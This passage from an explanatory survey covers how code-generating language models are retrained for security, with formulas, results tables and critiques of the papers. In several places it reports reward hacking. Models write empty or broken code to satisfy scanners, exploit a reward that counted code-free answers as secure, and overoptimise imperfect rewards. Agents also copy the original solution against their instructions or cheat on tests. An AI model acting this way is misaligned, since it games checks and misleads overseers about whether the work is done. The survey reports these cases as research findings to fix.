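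| After cleaning and thinning out two very common weaknesses | 465 |

That is about one usable repair in 312,000 commits. The 465 repairs covered 23 weaknesses in six programming languages.

Public code contains many more security repairs than this search kept. It dropped five out of six candidates because CodeQL couldn't analyse the project, usually due to a missing library. It also excluded repairs that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, repairs with uninformative commit messages, and repairs of flaws that CodeQL can't detect.

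SafeCoder's examples also contain only the functions that a commit changed, so they can omit code needed to understand a flaw that involves several functions. In the earlier failed-login program, a programmer could stop the log injection by adding `repr` to `describe_failure`. The resulting pair would show the model that function with and without `repr`, but would leave out the web form and the log that make `repr` necessary.

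Looser checks would produce more examples, but of lower quality. He and Vechev found a commit in an existing dataset labelled as a fix for a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The commit only renamed a directory, but it received the label because its message contained the words "path" and "fix". *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes a related problem in widely used datasets. These label the code before a security commit as vulnerable and the code after it as secure, although many changes in those commits are unrelated to security.

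This noise can outweigh the benefit of a larger dataset. He and Vechev compared their 803 hand-checked pairs with an unchecked collection about 19 times as large. Training on the smaller set led to more secure code and better results on functional tests.

Recent work still starts from a small number of real repairs. *AuraForge* (2026) presents a training set of 679 tasks from 344 projects for coding agents. It covers 177 types of weakness, far more than SafeCoder's data. To get more out of each task, the researchers generated security tests in addition to those the original programmers wrote. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, also started from real vulnerabilities, but had a language model produce and check the repairs.

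### Inventing the examples

A language model can also write both the flawed and the repaired program. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weakness descriptions in the CWE list. A language model turns each description into programming tasks likely to provoke that weakness. The model being corrected then attempts the tasks, and the method pairs its insecure answers with repaired versions. This approach concentrates on mistakes the model actually makes, and it doesn't depend on finding a commit for each weakness.

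ProSec then trains the model by preference optimisation, using a standard loss called SimPO. It first measures how much more probable the secure program is than the insecure one:

gap = average log(p) per token of the secure program − average log(p) per token of the insecure program

loss = −log σ(β × gap − γ)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the gap counts, and γ, which sets how far ahead the secure program should be.

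Suppose β = 10, γ = 5.4, and the average log(p) is −0.3 for the secure program and −0.2 for the insecure one. The model's average is slightly higher for the insecure program, so the gap is −0.1 and the loss is 6.40. If training changes the averages to −0.2 and −0.9, the gap rises to 0.7 and the loss drops to 0.18.

But averages of −0.8 and −1.5 give the same gap and the same low loss, even though the secure program is less probable than at the start. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both programs less probable, and the model can end up writing something else, which may not work.

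Xu and colleagues found that models trained with ProSec were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data, without becoming less useful. Some of the variants they tried for comparison also had low flaw rates but were much less useful.

### Concentrating on the tokens that matter

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, used invented examples and a mask like SafeCoder's. They collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's list and the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, along with 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely. They combined these into 10,000 prompts for GPT-4o, which wrote a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation for each. The dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs and covers 431 weaknesses.

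The model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to explain the possible flaw and then write the secure program. It was next trained with localized preference optimisation, which changes the SimPO loss in two ways. The new loss compares only the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs, so training can't widen the gap between their probabilities by changing the probabilities of unrelated code. It also includes a small amount of the supervised loss on the rest of the secure program, to keep that program probable.

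Hasan and colleagues tested the results on four older models. In this table, "Flagged" is the share of programs written for Security Eval, a set of security tasks, in which CodeQL or Bandit found any issue. "Solved" is the share of ordinary programming problems in the Python part of HumanEvalX that a model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Flagged: original | Flagged: supervised | Flagged: localized | Solved: original | Solved: supervised | Solved: localized |
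|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Supervised tuning on DiSCo roughly halved the share of flagged programs, and the localized method lowered it much further. Standard SimPO on the same pairs did no better than supervised tuning, with 27.6% to 32.9% of programs flagged, so most of the improvement in the second stage came from the mask.

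Hasan and colleagues report that usefulness improved, which is true compared with the original models. But Mistral gained almost ten points from supervised tuning and then lost more than eight of them in the localized preference training stage. Comparing only the starting and final scores hides this loss.

The same tradeoff is clearer in StarCoder2. When the researchers left out the ordinary loss on the rest of the program, the share of the model's code that scanners flagged fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 38.9% to 27.4%. Without that loss, models learned to write incoherent code in which the scanners found nothing wrong.

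SafeCoder did poorly in this test. The scanners flagged about half of its programs, compared with about 55% of those from the original models. Hasan and colleagues counted every issue that either scanner found, whereas SafeCoder's own test checked for one weakness at a time. This difference probably explains part of the drop from the results He and colleagues reported.

The researchers also counted types of weakness, a rough measure of whether recurring flaws disappeared. The original StarCoder2's programs contained 32 types. Localized preference optimisation eliminated eight of them and made most of the common ones much rarer. SafeCoder eliminated only one, SQL injection, which localized preference optimisation did not eliminate. One possible reason is that SafeCoder's training set includes SVEN's 204 pairs on that weakness.

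DiSCo's breadth may also help with flaws that are missing from the training set. Hasan and colleagues removed every pair about a weakness that appears in two of their test sets and trained StarCoder2 on the rest. The flagged share on Security Eval was 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% before retraining. That looks much better than SafeCoder's result on unseen weaknesses, but Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that CWE entries overlap. SQL injection, for example, falls under a broader entry for flawed database queries, CWE-943, so removing the examples listed under one entry may leave others that show the same repair.

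### What invented examples get wrong

A model can write enough training examples, but it makes security mistakes too. Hasan and colleagues scanned programs that GPT-4o had presented as secure and found issues in 37.4% of them. They sent the scanners' reports back to GPT-4o and asked for a revision, which reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but GPT-4o increasingly wrote overcomplicated code to pass the scans.

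The researchers trained StarCoder2 on different versions of the data to see how much this mattered. With the unrevised programs, 30.7% of StarCoder2's output was flagged, compared with 11.4% after one round of revision. After three rounds, the figure was 12.2%, and the model solved slightly fewer programming problems. Removing the flawed 12.7% made almost no difference to security. Perhaps the model can learn from a pair of programs as long as one is better than the other, even if the better one still has flaws.

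These figures cover only flaws that CodeQL and Bandit can find. If GPT-4o wrote a supposedly secure program with a flaw that neither tool detects, the program stayed in the training data as an example of good code. The same tools graded the trained models, so the test would have missed the flaw too. Hasan and colleagues also warn that invented programs may not resemble real software, and that a dataset full of insecure programs could help someone train a model to write insecure code.

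There is a more encouraging side to these results. Even when GPT-4o was told to pay attention to security, 53.2% of its programs on Security Eval were flagged, far more than the 11.4% of the much smaller model trained on its examples. GPT-4o evidently knew more about these flaws than its ordinary answers showed, and detailed prompts and scanner reports brought that knowledge out. (GPT-4o was still the far better programmer, solving 87.7% of the HumanEvalX problems against 38.9%. Nobody tested whether the Security Eval programs worked, so some of the smaller model's clean programs may simply not have done the job.)

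### Training a model to check for flaws

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of knowledge a normal part of how reasoning models reason. The group includes three of SafeCoder's four authors.

In one example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote a function that greets a website visitor by name but left it open to cross-site scripting. When told to write secure code, the model addressed security in its reasoning but only removed spaces around the name, which does nothing against the attack. After training with SecPI, it listed the weaknesses that might apply, identified cross-site scripting and neutralised the name before putting it on the page.

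To build the training set, Wang and colleagues used a language model to search a general programming dataset and found 1,327 Python problems where a careless solution could have a security flaw. They asked another model, DeepSeek R1, to solve each problem by naming possible CWE weaknesses, considering whether each applied, writing the code and then revising it. They then trained the target model on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and solutions but left out the security instructions, so the target model learned to follow these steps even when a request didn't mention security. Creating the data and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

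Wang and colleagues trained four open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. They checked whether the same program was both functional and secure, which the evaluations of SVEN, SafeCoder and DiSCo did not do. On CWEval, a set of short tasks, the secure-and-functional rate rose by an average of 9.3 points. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the four, gained the most, from 48.2% to 62.2%.

On BaxBench, which asks for complete server programs, the average gain was only 2.3 points. Training raised the share of working programs that were secure by 23.3 points, but either few programs worked to begin with or fewer worked after training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 2% to a loss of 6.8%.

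Although all the training examples were in Python, the secure-and-functional rate in other languages also rose, by 4.5 to 14 points. Security also improved when Wang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B only on injection flaws and tested it on errors in handling memory, and when they did the reverse.

It isn't clear by how much, because the published figures conflict. The paper's summary gives a gain of 9.9% for the first direction, while its table gives 8.9 points. The table also gives a secure-and-functional rate of 73.3% but says only 51.3% of working programs are secure. The first share can't exceed the second, so the two rows may have been swapped.

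Another experiment suggests why this training might transfer better than SafeCoder's. Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 which weakness each problem involved. This was the best way to get secure code from a model that hadn't been retrained, but training on the resulting reasoning worked much worse. Because DeepSeek R1 had been given the weakness, its reasoning didn't include a search for possible flaws, so the target model didn't learn to search for them. SafeCoder's masked loss likewise trains a model to write certain tokens without training it to look for the reason to write them.

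*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) builds on localized preference optimisation in a different way. It describes training one copy of a model on secure code and another on insecure code, then subtracting the original weights from each to get two sets of weight changes. The researchers add the secure changes to the original model and subtract a multiple of the insecure ones. They can adjust this multiple without retraining.

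### From older models to new ones

Most of the large gains were in models that are small and old by current standards. SVEN's main result is for a model with 2.7 billion weights, and the models for SafeCoder and DiSCo had at most 7 billion. Before security training, the scanners flagged 27% to 100% of these models' programs, depending on the model and the test, so there was plenty of room for improvement. SecPI extends the evidence to 70 billion weights, and its QwQ-32B result suggests that more capable models can also benefit, though QwQ-32B is far behind the leading models of late 2026.

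Outside researchers can retrain a closed model only through a service that its developer offers. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports doing this with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using programs in which CodeQL had found no weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't disclose the technique its service uses. Researchers can compare a model's code before and after the training, but if another company's model gives a different result, they can't tell whether the examples, the model or the training technique caused the difference.

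Improvements from retraining also don't carry over to an unrelated successor model. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out that each new family of models needs its own fine-tuning run. This complicates Gonze's claim that repairs accumulate through retraining, because the new family starts from different weights.

Developers can, however, reuse the examples for other models. He and colleagues added SVEN's 803 pairs to their own 465 and trained six models on the combined set of 1,268. A developer can keep adding repairs to such a set, but still has to train each new model on it and test that model again.

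## Retraining with rewards for secure code

SafeCoder and DiSCo teach a model from programs that someone else wrote. The model being trained may make different mistakes, and those mistakes change as its weights change. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs throughout training, so the training can correct the mistakes it makes at the time. (ProSec also starts from the model's own insecure answers, but it collects them once, before training.)

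### How a reward changes the model

As with Mellum 2, the model writes several programs for each task, and the training software runs functional tests on them. For secure code, the software also checks each program for flaws, using a static analyser, another language model or an attack on the running program. It then combines the results into a reward. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, use this one:

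reward = 0.5 × share of functional tests passed + 0.5 × security score

In the following invented example, the model has written four programs that look up an item in the shop's database. The security score is 1 if the check finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. Training again favours programs with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's average.

| Invented program | Tests passed | Security score | Advantage, security only | Advantage, full reward |
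|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query, works | 100% | 1 | +0.25 | +0.325 |
| Visitor's text in the command, works | 100% | 0 | −0.75 | −0.175 |
| Parameterised query, partly works | 40% | 1 | +0.25 | +0.025 |
| Empty program | 0% | 1 | +0.25 | −0.175 |

If the reward measures only security, training reinforces an empty program as much as one that works and is secure. Adding functional tests to the reward brings the empty program's score below average, but a program that works and has the security flaw still gets the same score.

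The model also learns nothing from a task if all four programs get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that this often happens when a program must pass every test to earn any reward, since weaker models rarely write one that does. Giving partial credit for each test passed, as in the formula above, makes identical rewards less likely.

### Programs that do nothing

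Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first tried rewarding a model only when their analyser found nothing wrong. The model learned to produce empty code or comments.

The final method, REAL, adds functional tests and gives a reward of −1 to any program that doesn't run. On a set of database tasks, models trained with REAL scored higher on both security and function than SafeCoder and the other methods tested, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. But the analyser that supplied the reward also graded the results.

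Functional tests are expensive to write for thousands of varied tasks. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, did without them. Their method, SecCoderX, compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

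The format score is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly. The security score is 2 if a separate 8-billion-parameter model finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, but −2 if it is less than half as long. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the grammatical structures of the two programs match.

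A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An insecure program of normal length earns 2. An empty program with the correct format earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so writing nothing now earns the lowest reward of the three.

Wu and colleagues scored each secure program a model wrote by the share of its functionality that worked. Retraining raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 32.5% to 35.8%, averaged over two sets of tasks, while SafeCoder and ProSec lowered it to about 20%. However, the gain was only 1.4 points on CWEval, which runs the programs. On the other set, a language model judged whether they worked.

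Removing the similarity score from the reward improved security but lowered functionality by 5.6 points, and the combined result rose by half a point. The similarity score had therefore helped keep the code working, but the loss in security slightly outweighed that benefit. The score also doesn't measure whether the old program worked.

### Learning the rules first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to reason about security rules before answering. Reinforcement learning alone failed in preliminary tests because the original model couldn't produce reasoning good enough to reward.

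Liu and colleagues therefore began with a stage called rule learning. They gave the model coding requests and the relevant rules, and it wrote an analysis followed by an answer. For a program that reads a YAML file, for example, the model should mention the risk of unchecked input in its analysis and choose the safe reader over the unsafe one. They kept only the answers that passed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on them, leaving out the hints about specific flaws.

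The reinforcement learning stage used about 143,000 requests. More than half tested whether the model wrote secure code, using Amazon's CodeGuru analyser to check the output. Others were ordinary programming problems with functional tests, basic security questions, and requests for help with attacks, which the model was supposed to refuse.

At first, an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. Answers without code always counted as secure, and the model learned to exploit this. Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that only secure code earned 1, while a refusal without code earned 0.8. Under this reward alone, a model that writes secure code less than 80% of the time would earn more by refusing. The model didn't resort to refusing, probably because the training also penalised refusals of harmless questions. The finished model answered 97.9% of a set of harmless requests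 that resemble attacks, up from 90.1% before training.

These are the results for a model with 14 billion weights:

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, security pass rate | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval, security pass rate | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval in Python, secure-and-functional rate | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
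| HumanEval+, problems solved | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+, problems solved | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the results on CodeLMSec. CodeQL graded that test, so the model hadn't simply learned to satisfy CodeGuru. But the secure-and-functional rate on CWEval didn't change. CWEval may be too small to detect a small gain, since its scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests it has only 25 tasks. Another possible reason is that PurpCode had functional tests only for the ordinary programming problems, so on the security tasks, a secure program that did the wrong thing could earn the full reward.

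### Rewarding single tokens

PurpCode gives each answer a single reward. If a 200-token program fails because of one wrong comparison, training makes all 200 tokens less probable, including the correct ones. Training needs many such programs to single out the faulty part.

*SecCodePRM* (2026) scores a program step by step as the model writes it. SRCode, a method from Quan and colleagues, works at a finer level by rewarding individual tokens.

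The training data was built from 3,289 C and C++ samples in PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerable functions. The samples covered 14 types of weakness. DeepSeek-R1 repaired each function with as few edits as possible, then reviewed its own repair. CodeQL and manual spot checks provided further quality control. The resulting dataset, PrimeVul+, contains 2,500 tasks that involve recognising a flaw, repairing one, or writing a secure function from a description.

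Quan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the first two kinds and used the third for reinforcement learning. Their paper's sample request for the third kind names the weakness to avoid, which ordinary users rarely do.

During reinforcement learning, a much larger teacher model reads each program. It lists the tokens that protect against an attack, such as those in a check that an index lies within an array, and decides whether the program has a flaw. Each token then receives:

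reward = ordinary reward + 0.2 if the token is protective + penalty ÷ number of tokens

The ordinary reward comes from a separate reward model. The penalty is 0 for a program without flaws and can reach −0.2 for one with a severe flaw.

Suppose a 100-token program has five protective tokens but also a severe flaw. Leaving aside the ordinary reward, each protective token gets 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.198, and each of the others gets −0.002. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty over all the tokens because a flaw often results from something missing, so no single token is responsible. The log injection in the failed-login program is an example.

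However, the two parts are unequal. The flawed program in this example still gets a total of 0.8 from them, and it could get more by adding checks unrelated to the flaw. Quan and colleagues don't report whether models learned to add such checks.

SRCode uses an algorithm called PPO to adjust the model's weights based on these rewards. A second network predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in the program, and training makes the model more likely to produce tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. The whole project took about 60 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors.

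The next table compares methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The CWEval column gives the secure-and-functional rate, and the other two give security pass rates.

| Training | CWEval, C and C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| SafeCoder | 19.2% | 87.2% | 70.8% |
| DiSCo | 23.1% | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning on PrimeVul+ | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
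| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards (SRCode) | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

SafeCoder and DiSCo raised the pass rate on CodeLMSec but lowered the share of code that was both secure and functional. Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model on all three tests when it used token rewards, and made it slightly worse on all three without them. PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on CWEval in C and C++, but Liu and colleagues had designed its security training for Python. It scored 52.0% in Python, compared with 54.2% for SRCode.

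Almost all the CWEval scores in C and C++ are multiples of 1/52, so the test probably had 52 tasks. SRCode's gain over the original model would then be five tasks, and its lead over PPO without token rewards would be four.

It is also uncertain how much of that lead comes from rewarding individual tokens, because removing the token rewards also removed the teacher's security judgement. A fairer comparison would have kept the teacher and used its judgement as a single score for the whole program.

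In one example from Quan and colleagues, the task was to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index was invalid. The code from the SRCode model returned −1. The code from the model trained without token rewards also detected the invalid index, but it then shut down the entire program, so anyone who could submit a bad index could stop the service.

### Higher rewards without better security

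Functional tests make it harder for a model to earn a reward with an empty program, but it can still earn one with a working program whose flaw the security check misses. To see whether this matters, Le and colleagues trained two Qwen models with six different security scores. In each case, half of the reward came from the security score and half from functional tests.

Two of the scores came from REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM. The third came from FALCON, Le and colleagues' own method, which runs the program and attacks it. A language model writes scripts that feed the program hostile input, and FALCON records what happens. For the failed-login program, such a script might submit a username with a line break and record what reaches the log. FALCON rejects scripts that fake an attack without using the program. Fixed rules then check the record for signs of harm. During reinforcement learning,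 a program loses its security score only if one of these rules finds a violation.

The remaining three scores averaged two of these methods. Le and colleagues then measured the secure-and-functional rate with tests that had played no part in training:

| Security score used in training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
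| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All the models earned steadily higher rewards during training. But when the smaller model was trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its secure-and-functional rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Le and colleagues say this is consistent with reward overoptimisation, in which a model gets better at raising an imperfect score but worse at the task the score is meant to measure. They don't show which code patterns the models used to raise their scores.

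Combining the two weaker scores didn't help, perhaps because both are computed without running the code and may miss some of the same flaws. Adding FALCON to either one helped a lot. In a separate test on known attacks, FALCON's fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for CodeQL, which missed two thirds of the flaws in the same code.

FALCON, like the final test, judges programs by running them, which may explain some of its advantage. It can only penalise flaws that its attacks trigger. Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same attack scripts throughout training could teach a model to resist those scripts in particular.

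### When the tests are wrong

The accuracy of rewards based on running code depends on the tests used. *AuraForge* compared two sets of security tests on 2,450 working solutions by coding agents. Programmers wrote one set when they repaired the original flaws, and a language model wrote the other. Both sets caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the programmers' tests rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the model's tests.

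Most of these errors occurred because the programmers' tests often required a detail of the original repair, such as a particular way of rejecting bad input, and rejected solutions that blocked the attack differently. The tests rejected every secure solution for 18% of the tasks that had at least one. Using such a test as a reward would penalize the model for writing secure programs.

Agents can also pass good tests without solving the task. AuraForge examined 5,174 runs on real projects whose earlier versions were still available. In 16% of the runs, the agent found and used the original solution, although its instructions prohibited this. AuraForge removed the project history and other copies of the solution before collecting training data.

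So far they have used their tests only to select successful runs for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on those runs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rate of secure, working solutions from 2.1% to 5.9% on the benchmark behind Kabanov's larger tasks. Most of the gain came from writing more working code, but the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from about 16% to 21%.

Removing every loophole before training may not be possible, because a model can discover new ones as it improves. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs faulty tests during training. When a run looks suspicious, the system proposes a repair and adopts it only if the repaired test blocks the loophole and still accepts valid solutions. In 20 experiments on general programming tasks, this reduced cheating from 36.9% to 0.06% and raised the share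 of new tasks that agents solved within eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%. The experiments didn't cover security, but security tests can have the same kind of fault.

### Results on a current model

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tried reinforcement learning on two larger, newer models, Gemma 4 31B and a 26-billion-weight model from the same family, with a reward for correctness, maintainability and security. Each retrained model wrote four programs per task, and Kadam used a ranking based partly on code analysers to select the best. Kadam compared each retrained model with its original under the same procedure, so that retrained models did not benefit from extra computation at the time of use.

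| Gemma 4 31B, best of four programs | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security alert | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| CWEval, secure-and-functional rate | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| BaxBench, secure-and-functional rate | 40.1% | 38.2% |

Retraining clearly reduced alerts. The differences on the two tests that run the code were too small to distinguish from chance, as they were for the smaller model. Kadam's reward had several aims, so a reward built around attacks on running programs, like FALCON's, might do better on a model of this size.

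## Whether retraining removes a flaw or replaces it

Kadam's retrained models triggered fewer alerts, but they didn't write noticeably more programs that were both secure and working. A falling flaw count can hide that outcome and others. Suppose a code generator puts SQL injection into 40 of 100 programs, and after retraining the count drops to 5 (the numbers are invented). The drop could mean any of four things:

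- The flaw is gone. The model writes a working parameterised query, however the programmer words the request.
- The flaw is gone only for familiar wordings. It returns when a request doesn't resemble the training examples.
- Another weakness has taken its place. For instance, the query is safe, but the program now shows visitors the database's error messages.
- The code no longer works. A program that never contacts the database can't have SQL injection.

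To tell these apart, a researcher has to reword the requests, look for every type of weakness and run the programs.

### Fine-tuning on ten scenarios

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues (2026) checked whether repairs introduce new weaknesses. They prepared ten unfinished web programs, each with a gap where a model might introduce a particular weakness. Five models filled each gap ten times in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. CodeQL, supplemented by a custom script for Go, found at least one weakness in 40% to 90% of the programs, depending on the model and language.

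The researchers then tried four remedies. Three were prompts: one showed the model a flawed example to avoid, one listed secure coding practices, and one had the model write its own security instructions. The fourth was fine-tuning, which they applied to GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. (OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.) They trained a separate copy of each model for each language, using 54 examples of secure code.

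Fine-tuning worked best, improving the severity-weighted score by about 80% on average. The score weights each weakness by its severity on a ten-point scale. Command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, counts 9.8, and an error message that reveals sensitive information counts 5.4. Replacing a command injection with such an error message would improve a program's score by 45%, although the program would still have a weakness. The share of programs with at least one weakness fell by about 65%.

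SQL injection disappeared from all four models' code, but this is weak evidence for retraining because showing the models a flawed example, the least effective remedy overall, also eliminated it. Other weaknesses were harder to remove. Path traversal fell by 87% for Gemini but 62% for GPT-4.1, and improper input validation (CWE-20) fell by only 33% for o4-mini. Missing limits on how often a visitor can send a request (CWE-770) also persisted. A parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, looks much the same in every program, whereas a sensible limit or input check depends on what the program is for.

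The training examples included secure ways to fill the same ten gaps that the researchers used for testing, so some of the improvement may come from models repeating answers they had already seen. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small check with three new programs targeting path traversal, SQL injection and poorly protected passwords. GPT-4.1's severity score in Python improved by 83% on the new programs, compared with 74% on the originals. DeepSeek's improvement in Java was smaller on the new programs, at 61% compared with 79%. The training therefore carried over to new code with the same types of weakness, though unevenly.

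Fine-tuning also left flaws that prompting could prevent. In a small experiment, adding the list of secure coding practices to the prompt made the fine-tuned models' code more secure in 13 of 17 comparisons.

### New weaknesses in repaired code

Ten scenarios in four languages make 40 combinations for each model. For each one, the researchers compared the types of weakness in the original programs with those in the new programs. These are the results for fine-tuning, converted from percentages to counts:

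| Result after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o4-mini | DeepSeek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original types gone, none new | 15 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
| Some original types gone, none new | 10 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 44 |
| No original types gone, none new | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| All original types gone, but new ones | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Original types remain, and new ones | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
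| No weaknesses before or after | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 25 |

A new type of weakness appeared in 17 of the 160 combinations, or about 11%. In nine of those 17, every original type had disappeared, so testing only for the original flaws would have shown a complete repair. With the three prompts, new types appeared about twice as often, in 19% to 22% of combinations for the same four models.

Some of these weaknesses may appear new only by chance, because each comparison uses ten programs from before retraining and ten from after. If a model puts a certain weakness into 5% of its programs and retraining has no effect on it, the probability that the weakness is absent from the first ten programs but present in the next ten is about 24%. Comparing the first ten programs with a second batch from the original model would show how often this happens without retraining.

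Other cases have a clearer cause. When DeepSeek followed its own security instructions, the most common new weakness was log injection, often in programs that handled logins or error messages. The researchers suggest that the model added logging as good practice but didn't neutralise the text it logged. This invented example shows how one repair could lead to another flaw:

```python
# Before: the visitor sees the database's error message (CWE-209)
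except Exception as error:
    return "Registration failed: " + str(error)

# After: the visitor sees a fixed message, but the log
# receives the username unchanged (CWE-117)
except Exception:
    logging.warning("Registration failed for " + username)
    return "Registration failed"
```

Models also added regular expressions to check visitors' input, and some were slow enough to stall the program. In both cases, the new flaw was in code the model had added to make the program safer or better. Fine-tuned models might make the same mistakes, but both cases the researchers examine in detail involve prompts.

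Improper input validation (CWE-20) was the most frequent new weakness for four of the five models, but CodeQL's rules may account for part of that result. In two of the study's printed examples, the line marked CWE-20 passes a visitor's text to a parameterised query. If CodeQL flags that line, repairing an SQL injection can itself trigger a new alert. The researchers checked the alerts by hand, and accepting any text as a username can cause other problems. Still, this is a much weaker case of one flaw replacing another than the log injection above.

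### The cost in working code

To see whether the repaired programs still did their job, the researchers had another model, GPT-6 Sol, write functional tests. The following figures are averages for the four fine-tuned models:

| Language | Improvement in severity score | Fall in programs with a weakness | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 88% | 87% | 86% | 71% |
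| Python | 87% | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| Java | 75% | 41% | 90% | 94% |
| JavaScript | 70% | 51% | 95% | 85% |

Go had the largest security gain but also the largest loss of function. Python came closest to a real repair, with far fewer weaknesses and almost no loss of function. These rates are calculated over tests rather than programs, so they don't show how many programs were both secure and fully working.

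Developers can partly control this trade-off. Like SVEN, *DeepGuard* (2026) includes a loss term that keeps the retrained model's probabilities close to the original ones. When the researchers removed that term for one 8-billion-weight model, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 93% to 98%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 87% to 74%. As a result, the secure-and-functional rate dropped from 81% to 73%.

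He and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models using SVEN's method with eight different weights on that term: settings that made the code more secure tended to make it less functional. Judging by its HumanEval scores, SafeCoder seemed to avoid this trade-off, but a model could still do well on ordinary problems while getting worse at tasks that involve security.

*CWEval* (2025), which introduced the test set of that name, tested SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B on tasks that check function and security together. The retrained model wrote much less code that was both secure and functional than the original model did. The paper suggests that the retrained model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

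Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, reached a similar conclusion with more than 2,300 Python tasks. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't retrain the model. Their score gives partial credit to programs that pass only some of the functional tests:

score = security × (e^p − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

Here security is 1 if the check finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of functional tests passed. A secure program that passes half the tests scores 0.38. When Dai and colleagues judged security and function together, they found that many of the methods made the original model worse. Models often deleted the vulnerable lines or wrote code unrelated to the task. CodeQL also missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities, so some code that seemed secure was still vulnerable.

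Prompting can cause the same trade-off as retraining. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that adding relevant CWE records to the prompt improved security in four open models but made their code work less often. Greater emphasis on security may cause a model to make more mistakes in the rest of the program.

### Rewording the request

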